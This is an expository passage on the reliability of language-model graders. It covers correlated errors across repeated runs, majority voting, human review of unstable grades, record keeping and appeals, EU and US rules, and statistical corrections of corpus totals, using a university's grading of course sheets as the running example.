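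Two hypothetical judges, each of which wrongly accepts 20% of incorrect responses, show the difference. The first makes its errors at random on each run, so it accepts any given incorrect response in about two of ten runs, and the majority grade is almost always right. The second accepts the same 20 of 100 incorrect responses on every run, so taking the majority of ten runs corrects none of its errors. The correlation between runs is 0 for the first judge and 1 for the second.

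For values in between, suppose that each rating has variance $\sigma^2$ and that any two ratings of the same response have correlation $\rho$. The average of $N$ ratings then has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\bigl[1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr]$$

If the ratings were independent, the variance would be $\sigma^2$ divided by their number. The effective number of ratings, $N_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of independent ratings that would give the same variance:

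$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

One of the models, Qwen3-8B, had a correlation of 0.711 with the test's original prompt. Ten of its ratings were therefore worth

$$\frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.711} \approx 1.35$$

independent ratings. More runs would hardly help, because as $N$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/\rho$, which is 1.41 here. The models with the lowest and highest correlations under that prompt were not very different in this respect:

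| Model | Correlation | 3 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.503 | 1.50 | 1.81 | 1.89 | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.711 | 1.24 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.41 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.885 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.13 |

Only the column for ten runs was measured, and the others were calculated from the formula. Across all models and prompts on the balanced test set, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and ten runs gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent runs. Treating ten runs as ten independent ratings would typically make the standard error about 2.7 times too small.

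Zhang and Martinez also simulated what this means for accuracy. They assumed a judge that accepts 15% of incorrect responses and rejects 10% of correct ones, and compared a single rating with the majority of ten:

| Correlation | One rating | Majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.3% right | 99.6% right |
| 0.25 | 86.5% | 92.7% |
| 0.50 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 0.75 | 86.2% | 86.7% |
| 0.90 | 86.5% | 86.5% |

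With independent errors, ten runs would nearly eliminate mistakes. At the correlations they measured, ten runs gain about two percentage points at best.

These correlations may not apply to other work. The study covers one kind of task, one temperature and no commercial models, and Zhang and Martinez say that their values describe only this setting. Grading course sheets with GPT-4o could give a lower or higher correlation. But the formula holds for any grader whose repeated labels are equally correlated. Lowering the temperature makes grades more repeatable and pushes the correlation towards 1, so, by the formula, a university that makes its grades more stable learns less about them from a second run.

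### Why the standard method missed the error rate in all 42 settings

Because human labels are expensive, statisticians have methods for estimating a judge's error rates from its repeated ratings alone. The standard method, fitting a latent class model, treats the true labels as unknown and searches for the combination of labels and error rates that best explains the ratings. It assumes that errors in different runs are independent for responses with the same true label.

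Suppose that 50 of 100 responses are correct and that a judge grades all 100 in each of ten runs. Every time, it accepts the 50 correct responses and the same 10 incorrect ones, and rejects the other 40. Its false acceptance rate, the share of incorrect responses that it accepts, is 20%. The statistician sees only that 60 responses were accepted in all ten runs and 40 in none.

If errors were independent, the probability of accepting an incorrect response ten times in a row would be $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. The method therefore classifies the 10 incorrect responses as correct. It estimates that 60% of the responses are correct and that the judge makes almost no errors. It gives these estimates very little uncertainty because it treats the 1,000 ratings as independent and they all fit this explanation.

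The same thing happened with the real data. Zhang and Martinez calculated a 95% interval for the false acceptance rate in each of 42 settings (seven models, three prompts and two test sets). None of the intervals contained the rate calculated from the human labels. On the balanced test set, the intervals averaged only 4 percentage points wide. The method also underestimated the sum of the two error rates in all 42 settings, typically by 31 points.

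Zhang and Martinez propose a version that allows for correlated errors. On the balanced test set, its intervals contained the false acceptance rate in 19 of 21 settings. This makes them much more trustworthy, but they are also much less informative because they were 53 points wide on average. In their simulations, this version still underestimated the errors when the correlation was 0.75 or higher. In the example with 100 responses, no method could get the answer from the ratings alone, because a perfect judge looking at 60 correct responses would produce the same ratings.

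Human labels help more than extra runs. In the 35 settings where the judge accepted correct responses more often than incorrect ones, revealing the true label for 10% of the responses cut the average error in the estimated share of correct responses from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points. The labelled responses had nearly the same mix of correct and incorrect ones as the whole set, so the gain would be somewhat smaller with a simple random sample. The labels also didn't help identify which of the other responses were correct.

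### Unstable grades as a sign of ambiguous documents

A grade that changes between runs could be useful, even if a stable one proves little. A sheet that gets Clear in three runs and Potential in two is probably close to the border between them, and experts might hesitate over it too. Relins and Birks chose a temperature of 0.7 partly for this reason. At temperature zero, a sheet with a 51% chance of Clear can look as certain as one with 99%.

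There is good evidence that disagreement between different models can reveal ambiguity. *The signal is the ceiling* found that predictions were more accurate and more stable when the comment clearly matched the rating, though it varied the prompt and the model and did not repeat identical runs. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three doctoral students label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The models disagreed more on texts that the students also disagreed on. When the team clarified a vague set of instructions, agreement increased among the students and between students and models.

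It is less clear that changes within one model do the same. A model can have a near tie between grades for reasons unrelated to the text's meaning, such as an unusual word or its training. It can also apply an arbitrary rule to an ambiguous text very consistently, as GPT-4o may have done with VUB's internships.

Other measures of a model's uncertainty have similar problems. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, the models' confidence matched their own repeated answers better than it matched people's labels. Zhang and Martinez asked models to rate the difficulty of each item, and the ratings correlated only weakly with actual errors (0.18 to 0.31).

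The police study gives mixed evidence on whether agreement between runs shows that a label is correct. Of the 190 labels that Relins and Birks corrected, 164 were in the group they called "uncertain". But this group included texts that the model had graded "weak" five times in a row, so not every uncertain label changed between runs. Relins and Birks had also deliberately picked many uncertain texts for review. The 18 faulty labels for substance misuse were in the group that seemed certain.

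Suppose that 60 of 1,000 course sheets change grade between two runs, and that the first run graded 30 of those wrongly, along with 70 of the 940 whose grades stayed the same. A sheet whose grade changed is then almost seven times as likely to have been graded wrongly in the first run as one whose grade didn't (50% compared with 7.4%), so it makes sense to read the changed sheets first. But a university that read only those would miss 70 of the 100 wrong grades.

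Comparing two runs also misses many borderline sheets. A sheet with a 90% chance of being graded Clear gets the same grade in both runs 82% of the time, so it would usually end up in the stable group.

A university can test whether a grade that changes between runs is a useful sign that a sheet is hard to grade. Two experts could separately grade 50 sheets whose grade changed and 50 whose grade stayed the same. If the experts disagree on 20 of the first group and 5 of the second, the changes point to sheets that are hard to grade. If they disagree on 8 and 7, the changes probably come from something else, and the university would need another way to find ambiguous sheets.

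## What an institution should do with grades that vary

The model may grade the same course sheet Clear risk on some runs and Potential risk on others, but the lecturer gets only one email, so the university needs a rule for turning varying grades into one decision. It should choose the rule before it sees any grades. Otherwise, staff can keep running the model until it gives the grade they expected.

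There are six main options, which an institution can combine:

| Option | Best case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one recorded run | Cheap, and good enough when a wrong grade costs little | Chance decides the borderline grades, and nobody knows which ones they are |
| Force deterministic computation | An auditor can reproduce every grade | Borderline documents look as certain as the rest |
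| Take a majority vote over several runs | Steadies documents that usually get the same grade | Hardly helps borderline documents |
| Use several different models | Can reveal an error that one model makes on every run | Different models share many of their errors |
| Report a probability | Readers can see which grades are doubtful | Somebody still has to decide what to do at 60% |
| Send unstable documents to a person | Experts spend their time on doubtful cases | Misses wrong grades that never change |

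### Which documents a majority vote helps

Suppose the model grades a sheet Clear with probability $p$ on each run and "not Clear" otherwise. Two single runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. In a vote over five runs, Clear wins with probability

$$V = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

and two separate five-run votes disagree with probability $2V(1-V)$:

| Chance of Clear on one run | Two single runs disagree | Clear wins a five-run vote | Two five-run votes disagree |
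|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 68% | 43% |
| 70% | 42% | 84% | 27% |
| 80% | 32% | 94% | 11% |
| 90% | 18% | 99% | 1.7% |

Voting works well for the 90% sheet but barely reduces disagreement on the 60% sheet. Getting disagreement on that sheet below 5% would take more than 90 runs per vote. Those runs would only show that the model grades the sheet Clear slightly more often than not, which is weak evidence about what an expert would choose.

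Voting also makes a wrong grade more likely when the model prefers it. If a sheet deserves Clear but the model gives it that grade on only 30% of runs, a five-run vote is right just 16% of the time. Voting therefore helps on documents where the model usually, but not always, gives the right grade.

In an invented catalogue of 1,000 sheets, 850 always get the same grade, 100 have a 90% chance of being graded Clear and 50 have a 60% chance. About 42 grades would change between two single runs, and about 23 between two majority votes of five runs each. The university would pay for five times as many runs to remove fewer than half of the changes, and nearly all the rest would be on the 60% sheets.

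With three grades, a vote can end in a tie, such as two Clear, two Low and one Potential. Since the grades have an order, the university can take the median, which here is Potential. The invented course with an 80% exam had a 67% chance of being graded Clear, a 24% chance of Potential and a 9% chance of Low. Two single runs on that course disagree 49% of the time, while the medians of two sets of five runs disagree 33% of the time.

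### Sending unstable documents to a person

A cheaper design runs the model three times on each sheet, accepts unanimous grades and sends the other sheets to a person. If a sheet is graded Clear in 90% of runs, three runs will reveal this instability only 27% of the time. But when the three grades match, they are almost always Clear, because the chance of three Clears is 72.9% and the chance of three "not Clear" grades is 0.1%.

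A person should read the borderline sheets, which get the same grade in only 60% of runs. If staff read every sheet that gets different grades across three runs, they would read about 63 sheets in the invented catalogue, including 36 (72%) of the 50 borderline ones. With five runs, they would read about 87, including 46 of the 50. Reading 87 sheets at ten minutes each would take less than 15 hours. Staff should also read a random sample of the sheets that get the same grade in every run, because all the runs can make the same mistake.

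### Reporting a probability

Instead of choosing one grade, the university could report that a sheet got Clear in three of five runs. *Randomness In Large Language Models* (Coqueret, Llull and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that researchers should treat a model's outputs as draws from a distribution instead of fixed measurements.

Five runs give only a rough estimate of the distribution, though. If three of the five give Clear, the 95% Wilson interval for how often the model would choose that grade is 23% to 88%. Readers may also take "60% Clear" to mean a 60% chance that the sheet deserves the grade, when it describes only how often the model chooses it. Expert labels can help estimate the chance that the grade is deserved. If experts read 50 sheets that got Clear in three of five runs and agree with that grade on 20, then 40% is a better estimate of that chance for similar sheets than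 60%.

### Finding legally privileged documents

In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over thousands of documents, but it can usually withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, which are called privileged documents. *Exploiting the Randomness of Large Language Models (LLM) in Text Classification Tasks* (Huffman, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on finding them. The settings that control randomness had minimal effect on classification performance, but a method that uses the randomness could improve accuracy significantly.

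These two findings are compatible because overall performance can stay the same while individual labels change, and repeated runs can correct errors that vary between runs. Huffman and colleagues also suggest that less variable output would increase companies' and regulators' confidence in sanctions compliance checks, but that confidence would be justified only if accuracy also improved.

A majority vote may be the wrong rule for this task, since a missed document can give the opponent a company's legal advice, while a false alarm costs a lawyer a few minutes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 documents are privileged, and the model flags each of them on 60% of runs and each of the others on 5%. After three runs, a law firm could have its lawyers read the documents flagged at least twice, or all those flagged even once:

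| Rule | Privileged documents found | False alarms | Documents to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in at least two of three runs | 32 of 50 | 7 | 39 |
| Flagged in at least one of three runs | 47 of 50 | 135 | 182 |

Most clients would think it well worth reading 143 more documents to avoid disclosing 15 privileged ones, but the same rule would be a bad way to decide which courses lose funding.

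### Several models and 6,954 survey questions

Webb's Federal Survey Concept Mapper treats different models as separate raters, much as a research team treats human coders. *Classification & Coding Workflows*, a chapter of an online book, describes how it sorted 6,954 survey questions into 152 subtopics. Two models from different companies labelled every question without seeing each other's answers, and the software then followed fixed rules:

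| Result | Share of questions | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic and subtopic | 68.5% | Accept the label |
| Different topics, both models at least 90% confident | 11.8% | Keep both labels |
| Other disagreements | 19.7% | Have a stronger model read both answers and decide |

About 38 questions (0.55%) were left for human experts. *The Ensemble & Multi-Model Playbook*, a later chapter, puts the share at about 3%, or roughly 209 questions. Labelling by two models cost about $15 and took two hours, though designing and checking the system cost far more.

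Keeping two labels was sensible because a wrong extra topic only caused some unnecessary comparisons later. A university could likewise tell a lecturer that her sheet is on the border between Clear and Potential risk, but it would have to either withdraw a course's funding or leave it in place.

Agreement between the two models, measured by kappa, was 0.839 for the five broad topics and 0.687 for the subtopics, but this doesn't show how many of the accepted labels were right. A manual spot check found the double labels defensible, but it did not use a statistical sample, and nobody logged the individual reviews.

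In a later stage, three models rated whether pairs of questions from different surveys could be combined. Their agreement on feasibility, measured by kappa, was 0.537. Three stronger models then read all the earlier ratings, with the companies' names removed and the order shuffled, and reached a kappa of 0.843. The chapter presents this as a sign that the task is well defined. But the stronger models had all read the same ratings, so they would probably have agreed more even if those ratings were wrong.

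An institution that cannot afford two complete runs can use the second model on only part of the corpus. The *Playbook* recommends choosing the documents the first model graded with the least confidence, plus a random sample of those it graded confidently.

### Whether determinism solves the problem

If each document got the same grade every time, most of these rules would be unnecessary. *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead* (Kieffaber et al.) even calls "amendable consistency" a judge's highest aim. There is a good case for consistency in grading too. A deterministic grader gives a document the same grade whoever runs it, so an auditor can reproduce the result, and once staff find a bad rule, they can correct every grade it affected.

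Kieffaber et al. are promoting their own classifier, which they report gave perfectly consistent answers across all variants of a prompt. This is a harder test than repeating one prompt, because many deterministic graders would answer a repeated prompt the same way every time but change their answers when the prompt varied.

Two lecturers teach similar courses with the same assessment and no AI rules. One course sheet reads "The paper, written at home, counts for 30% of the mark." The other reads "30% of the mark is for a paper written at home." A deterministic model scores the first sheet 1.51 for Clear and 1.50 for Potential, and the second sheet the other way round, so it rates the first course Clear risk and the second Potential risk on every run.

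An auditor could reproduce both grades, but nothing in the rubric justifies the difference between them, so at least one is wrong. Random sampling at a temperature of 1 would have given both sheets almost the same chance of each grade. Always picking the highest score gave them different grades every time because of a difference of 0.01.

Every grading system has a boundary somewhere, and a somewhat arbitrary boundary can still be defensible. If the pass mark for an exam is 50, a student with 49 points fails and a student with 50 passes, but points measure what the exam is about, and students can know the pass mark in advance. A university could similarly defend a rule that a course is a Clear risk if unsupervised work is worth more than 25% of the mark, but it couldn't defend a rule about the order of words in a sentence.

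Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision by an algorithm is not usually a moral wrong in itself, but becomes a serious concern when the same algorithm, or several algorithms based on the same data, shut the same person out of many opportunities. On this view, a lecturer who gets one needless email has little to complain about. But if the university also uses her grade for a ranking and a budget, and does so every year, the same error harms her each time, whereas random errors would at least fall on different lecturers.

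Random grading is not a good alternative. Drawing lots can be a fair way to allocate something scarce, such as ten places on a training course, among people with an equal claim to it. Correct grades are not scarce in this way, because the university can have somebody read the sheet.

The reasons in a report can be arbitrary as well. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) found that explanations of a model's decisions can depend on randomness in its training. It argues that if a court's system could produce many plausible explanations for a judgment, giving the litigant only one would be at least partly arbitrary. Keeping the model fixed would produce the same explanation every time, but wouldn't make it a better choice than the others.

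Randomness is only one source of instability. Stein et al. (2026), writing about legal interpretation with language models, treat the choice of model, the wording of the prompt and the implementation as separate sources. A university can test whether grades depend on irrelevant details by rewording 100 sheets without changing any facts and grading both versions. If repeated runs change no grades but rewording changes eight, the grader is repeatable but still sensitive to wording. Determinism is useful for audits, but the university should run this test before relying on it.

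### Matching the response to the stakes

The right amount of checking depends on what happens to people who get a bad grade:

| Use of the grade | Reasonable minimum |
|---|---|
| Advisory email | One recorded run, a tested error rate and an easy way to reply |
| Public ranking | Several runs, expert review of unstable documents and of a random sample, and broad bands instead of exact ranks |
| Loss of funding | A decision by people who have read the document and checked the practice |

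VUB's single run was defensible for an advisory email. A wrong grade took up some of a lecturer's time and perhaps irritated them, and five runs would not have corrected the internships that the model consistently misgraded. Verbeken and colleagues recommend that automated messages contain explicit caveats, that lecturers have a clear way to contest a grade, and that universities keep automated guidance separate from official policy.

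Even a few borderline grades can change a ranking. Suppose two programmes each have ten courses that always get Clear and four with a 60% chance of it. The programmes are equally good, but if they are ranked by their number of Clear grades, a single run will put one above the other by chance 72% of the time. Grouping programmes into broad bands reduces this problem, although a programme close to the edge of a band can still move to the next one.

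When funding is at stake, a model can help choose which documents people read first, but its grade should not be a reason for the decision. Staff should also read some documents that the model did not flag, because otherwise no one will review the courses it wrongly graded Low risk.

People may also use the grades for more serious decisions after the run. VUB sent programme directors files with the grades of all their courses. A director could later use such a file to decide who teaches what, although the university had tested the grades only for advisory emails. An institution should therefore state in the file what the grades are for, and require new checks before any more serious use.

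### Records to keep

Six months after a run, the university may need to explain why a course got its grade. The Concept Mapper's records were not designed for this, and it took several days to reconstruct which models, prompts and intermediate answers had produced the results.

The *Playbook* lists a minimum record for each document, including the model version, the prompt version, the raw output and the rule that produced the final label. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) likewise recommends archiving raw outputs. For a course sheet, the record could look like this:

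| Item | What to store |
|---|---|
| Text | The web page, and the exact text that the script sent to the model |
| Prompt | The full system prompt and its version number |
| Model | The dated snapshot, or the name and date if there is no snapshot |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, output format and seed, where available |
| Runs | The full output and time of every run, including failed ones |
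| Decision | The final grade, the rule behind it and any change by a person |

VUB stored each scraped page with its web address and the time of collection, which covers part of the first row. Keeping every run matters because, if only the final grade is on file, a sheet graded Clear in three of five runs looks the same as one graded Clear in all five. At about 5 kilobytes per report, five runs over VUB's catalogue would take up less than 120 megabytes.

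US federal agencies may not have to keep all of this. Using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record, according to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which was reported as new in August 2026 (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). AI material can become a federal record if, for example, an agency relies on it to make a decision. Even then, the agency may be allowed to destroy "intermediary" records once it has created the next record. An agency that wants to explain its grades later should therefore decide before the run to keep every output.

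### Notice, appeal and human review

People can contest a grade only if they know how the institution produced it. The notice to a lecturer should state that a language model graded the sheet, include the text the model received, and explain which facts led to the grade and how to correct any that are wrong. If different runs gave different grades, the notice should state that too.

An institution should not treat running the model again as an appeal. A sheet with a 90% chance of Clear on each run has a 41% chance of getting another grade at least once in five new runs, so lecturers who kept asking for reruns would do better than those who accepted the first grade. Staff could also abuse reruns by repeating them until they got the grade they wanted.

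An appeal should go to a person who reads the sheet and the lecturer's reply before seeing the model's grade. That person needs to know the subject, have enough time and be able to change the grade without permission from whoever ran the scan. Officials at the Veterans Affairs department had 11 hours for 1,049 contract actions, which was not enough for this kind of review. If lecturers appealed one in ten of VUB's 2,824 Clear risk grades and each appeal took half an hour, the university would need about 141 hours of staff time.

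The university should also record how often reviewers change a grade. If they leave the grade unchanged in all 200 appeals, the grades may be excellent, or the reviewers may be approving them without much thought. A second reviewer who reads 30 of those cases without knowing the first reviewer's decision can help show which is true. When an appeal succeeds because of a general error, such as a misread internship, staff should look for the same error in other sheets, since most lecturers will not appeal.

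### European and US rules in late 2026

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* lists scoring exams, sorting job applications and credit scoring as examples. VUB's scan graded course sheets and sent advice, so it probably falls outside this group. If a university used the grades to evaluate lecturers, the rules on managing workers might apply.

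Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects" throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions must state the accuracy levels and how developers measured them. The wording does not clearly require the same document to get the same grade every time. A system that grades 87% of documents correctly in every run has consistent accuracy, even if it gets different documents wrong each time. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article's robustness provisions.

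These duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for uses such as education and employment to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The rules for AI in regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. The delay was partly because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards. By October they had published only one, on quality management. Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment mostly gave more time to comply and left the law's excessive demands in place.

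The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (2025) already sets binding rules for US federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to education, credit and government services. Agencies must test this AI before use, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. They must also give the people affected access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, though the memo allows waivers and exempts small pilots.

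FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes mixed compliance. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported that it had complied and filled in the required information for 90 high-impact AI uses. The State Department's inventory had no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements.

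Much therefore depends on how an agency classifies its systems. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category. A month later, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), an inspector general found that the Small Business Administration needed better classifications for high-impact uses. The agency had identified no such uses in its inventory that spring.

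Under the memo, a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency's argument that staff make the final choice should not be enough to show that a grade isn't a principal basis for a decision. Records of the reviews would help to show how much staff rely on the grade. If they approve nearly every grade after less than a minute, the grade is the principal basis for the decision.

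## Corpus totals and changes from year to year

VUB's lecturers received grades for their own courses, while the university's leadership received totals. The share of course sheets graded Clear risk was 60.3% in the first year and 48.2% in the second. A total is not necessarily more reliable than the grades behind it, because false alarms and missed cases cancel out only by coincidence.

### Why errors rarely cancel out

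The invented grader from the first section labels 80% of the true Clear sheets correctly (its sensitivity) and 60% of the others (its specificity). The total it reports for 1,000 sheets depends on how many of them really are Clear:

| True share of Clear | Missed sheets | False alarms | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 360 | 44% |
| 30% | 60 | 280 | 52% |
| 67% | 133 | 133 | 67% |
| 90% | 180 | 40 | 76% |

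The errors cancel out only when the true share of Clear sheets is 67%. The grader reports too many Clear sheets when the share is lower and too few when it is higher. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives this pattern for any imperfect grader. Grading 100,000 sheets instead of 1,000 would not remove the bias, because the false alarms and missed sheets would grow in proportion.

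Totals for rare categories are especially prone to error, because nearly every document falls outside the category and could be a false alarm. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds that the false alarm rate is the main source of error for these categories. If 2% of sheets belong to a category, a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% would report 6.7%, more than three times the true share.

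### Correcting the 60.3%

If the sensitivity and specificity are known, the error in the total can be reversed. Let $\theta$ be the true share, $p$ the share the model reports, $se$ the sensitivity and $sp$ the specificity. The model's Clear grades consist of true Clear sheets that it recognises and other sheets that it flags by mistake:

$$p = se\,\theta + (1 - sp)(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

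$$\theta = \frac{p + sp - 1}{se + sp - 1}$$

VUB did not publish its model's sensitivity or specificity, so any correction of its 60.3% has to assume them. With Potential and Low risk merged into "not Clear", two plausible assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected share | Sheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 58% | About 2,700 |
| 80% | 95% | 74% | About 3,450 |

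These graders would agree with experts on 86% and 84% of the sheets, so VUB can't tell from an agreement figure like the 87% in its pilot which correction is closer to the truth. It would also need to know how many of the errors were false alarms and how many were missed sheets.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured both rates for GPT-5.4, which had to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (87.1%) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (96.8%). With these rates, a reported share of 10% is corrected to 8.1%. A reported share of 3% is below the 3.2% expected from false alarms alone, so the corrected figure would be negative and is set to zero.

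A grader's totals are hard to correct when it misses most defects. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model that checked automated transaction agents caught about 20% of the known kinds of defect. If such a checker reports defects in 10% of cases, the true share could be between 29% and 56%, depending on the assumed error rates. If it reports none, the correction formula cannot estimate the true share.

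Even good error rates are estimates. Suppose VUB's 90% and 80% were measured on 100 sheets that experts had graded Clear and 100 they had graded not Clear. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend for the share of Clear sheets would then run from 50% to 65%. If the experts had instead graded 200 random sheets and found 115 Clear, the interval would be 51% to 64%, so the model's 4,684 grades would not have improved the estimate of the total.

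Lee and colleagues calculate that a model with equal sensitivity and specificity helps only if both are above about 85%. The threshold is higher if the true share is far from 50%. They tested seven models on predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, and none was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier test, GPT-4.1 mini was good enough.

### Grading everything and checking a random sample

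A simpler way to correct a total is to measure the error in the total directly. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. For VUB it would have four steps:

1. The model grades all 4,684 sheets and puts 60.3% in Clear risk.
2. The team draws 200 sheets at random, and experts grade them without seeing the model's grades.
3. The team compares the two sets of grades. Say the model graded 122 of the 200 sheets Clear and the experts 112, with 20 false alarms and 10 missed sheets. The model's count is then 5 percentage points too high.
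4. The team subtracts the 5 points from 60.3%, which gives 55.3%.

The 95% interval is about 50% to 61%. The experts' 200 grades alone would give 56%, with an interval from 49% to 63%. Here the model helps, making the result about as precise as one from 330 expert grades. It helps because the model and the experts agreed on 170 of the 200 sheets. The correction depends less on which sheets were sampled when they disagree less.

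Egami and colleagues proposed design-based supervised learning in the same year. It follows the same steps but first improves the model's grades. If experts agree with only 40% of the model's Clear grades for internships in the checked sample, the method counts each unchecked internship sheet graded Clear as 0.4 of a Clear sheet instead of 1. It learns these patterns on one part of the sample and applies them to another to keep the test fair.

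Both methods can be written as a corrected value for each document. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, give it as

$$\tilde Y_i = g_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i - g_i)$$

where $g_i$ is the prediction for document $i$ (1 for Clear and 0 for not Clear, or something in between), $Y_i$ is the expert label, $S_i$ is 1 if an expert checked the document and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the document was chosen for checking. An unchecked document keeps its prediction. A checked document also stands for the unchecked ones, so its error counts $1/\pi_i$ times, which at VUB would be about 23 times.

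A sheet that the model wrongly graded Clear would therefore get the value $1 + 23.4 \times (0 - 1) = -22.4$. This makes no sense as a grade for one course, but the average over all courses is right. The corrected values can also be used to compare groups of courses, such as bachelor's and master's. They do not help a lecturer whose sheet got a wrong grade that nobody checked.

The correction works even if the predictions are poor, because it relies on the known sampling probabilities; poor predictions only widen the interval. A team can therefore check half of the internship sheets and 2% of the others, as long as it records these probabilities and uses them to weight the results. VUB's hand-picked pilot has no such probabilities. Its 1% check was random, but the reviewers saw each report's grade. With 47 sheets, the correction would also be uncertain by about 11 points either way.

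When the human labels also contain errors, an expert can review a random sample of them to correct for those errors first. Chew and Williams found that keeping the imperfect labels in the calculation gave 10–17% less error than using only the expert-reviewed labels.

Nakamura and colleagues object to correcting towards human labels at all. In their tests, recent models agreed with careful human coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other, so when a model and a coder disagree, the model may not be wrong. They propose reporting a range that reflects how much several models disagree. In a simple version, if the models all grade 50% of sheets Clear and disagree on another 12%, the university would report 50–62%. Such a range is useful when the rubric is ambiguous, but it would not reveal a mistake that all the models make. If the university has decided that a supervised internship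 is not a Clear risk, it still needs expert labels to check whether the models follow that decision.

### Using one set of error rates for two groups

Expert labels are expensive, so it would be convenient to measure the errors once and reuse the result every year. Lee and colleagues show that this can work with the Rogan–Gladen formula, even if the true share changes, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Reusing the 5-point error from the invented check would not work, because the same grader's count would be 13 points too high if the true share fell to 30%.

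But the sensitivity and specificity may change too. Suppose half the courses in a health faculty and half in a law faculty deserve Clear risk. The model's sensitivity is 90% in both, but its specificity is 90% in law and 60% in health, where it misreads internships. It would grade 65% of the health courses and 50% of the law courses as Clear risk, a false difference of 15 points. Correcting both figures with the average specificity of 75% would increase the difference to 23 points, because the formula divides it by $0.90 + 0.75 - 1 = 0.65$.

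Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this. Two models answered biology questions, and Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Mistral Large graded the answers and put Gemma 12.7 points behind. It was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models widened the gap to 33 points. A version of prediction-powered inference with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

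A new catalogue is another group in this sense. VUB's emails had recommended adding AI rules to the sheets, so the second catalogue probably contained more of them. The model may have graded these rules more or less accurately than it graded sheets that didn't mention AI. The safest approach is to check a new random sample each year.

### How the choice of model and prompt changes conclusions

The model and the prompt also affect which errors end up in a total. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes choosing a model as implicitly choosing "a particular error profile". In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such choices lead researchers to a wrong conclusion. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science and had 18 models label the texts with several prompts each, producing 13 million labels.

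They then tested 2,361 hypotheses of the kind a researcher might have, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they checked whether the difference between two groups of texts was statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would usually produce. They did this once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels:

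| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference where the human labels show none | 26% | 26% |
| Misses a difference that the human labels show | 32% | 59% |
| Finds a difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% |

The overall risk is the average of two figures, the first row and the sum of the next two rows. GPT-4o had the lowest risk of the 18 models. Some tasks with accuracy scores (F1) above 0.93 still had risks above 50%, so accurate labels did not guarantee a correct conclusion.

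These errors were accidental, but a researcher could try several models and prompts and report only the combination that gives the desired result. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one of the combinations tested produced a false one. For 98.1% of the hypotheses with a real difference, at least one combination missed it, and for 68.3%, at least one reversed it. With only the seven best models, false differences were still possible for 69.7% of the hypotheses with no real difference.

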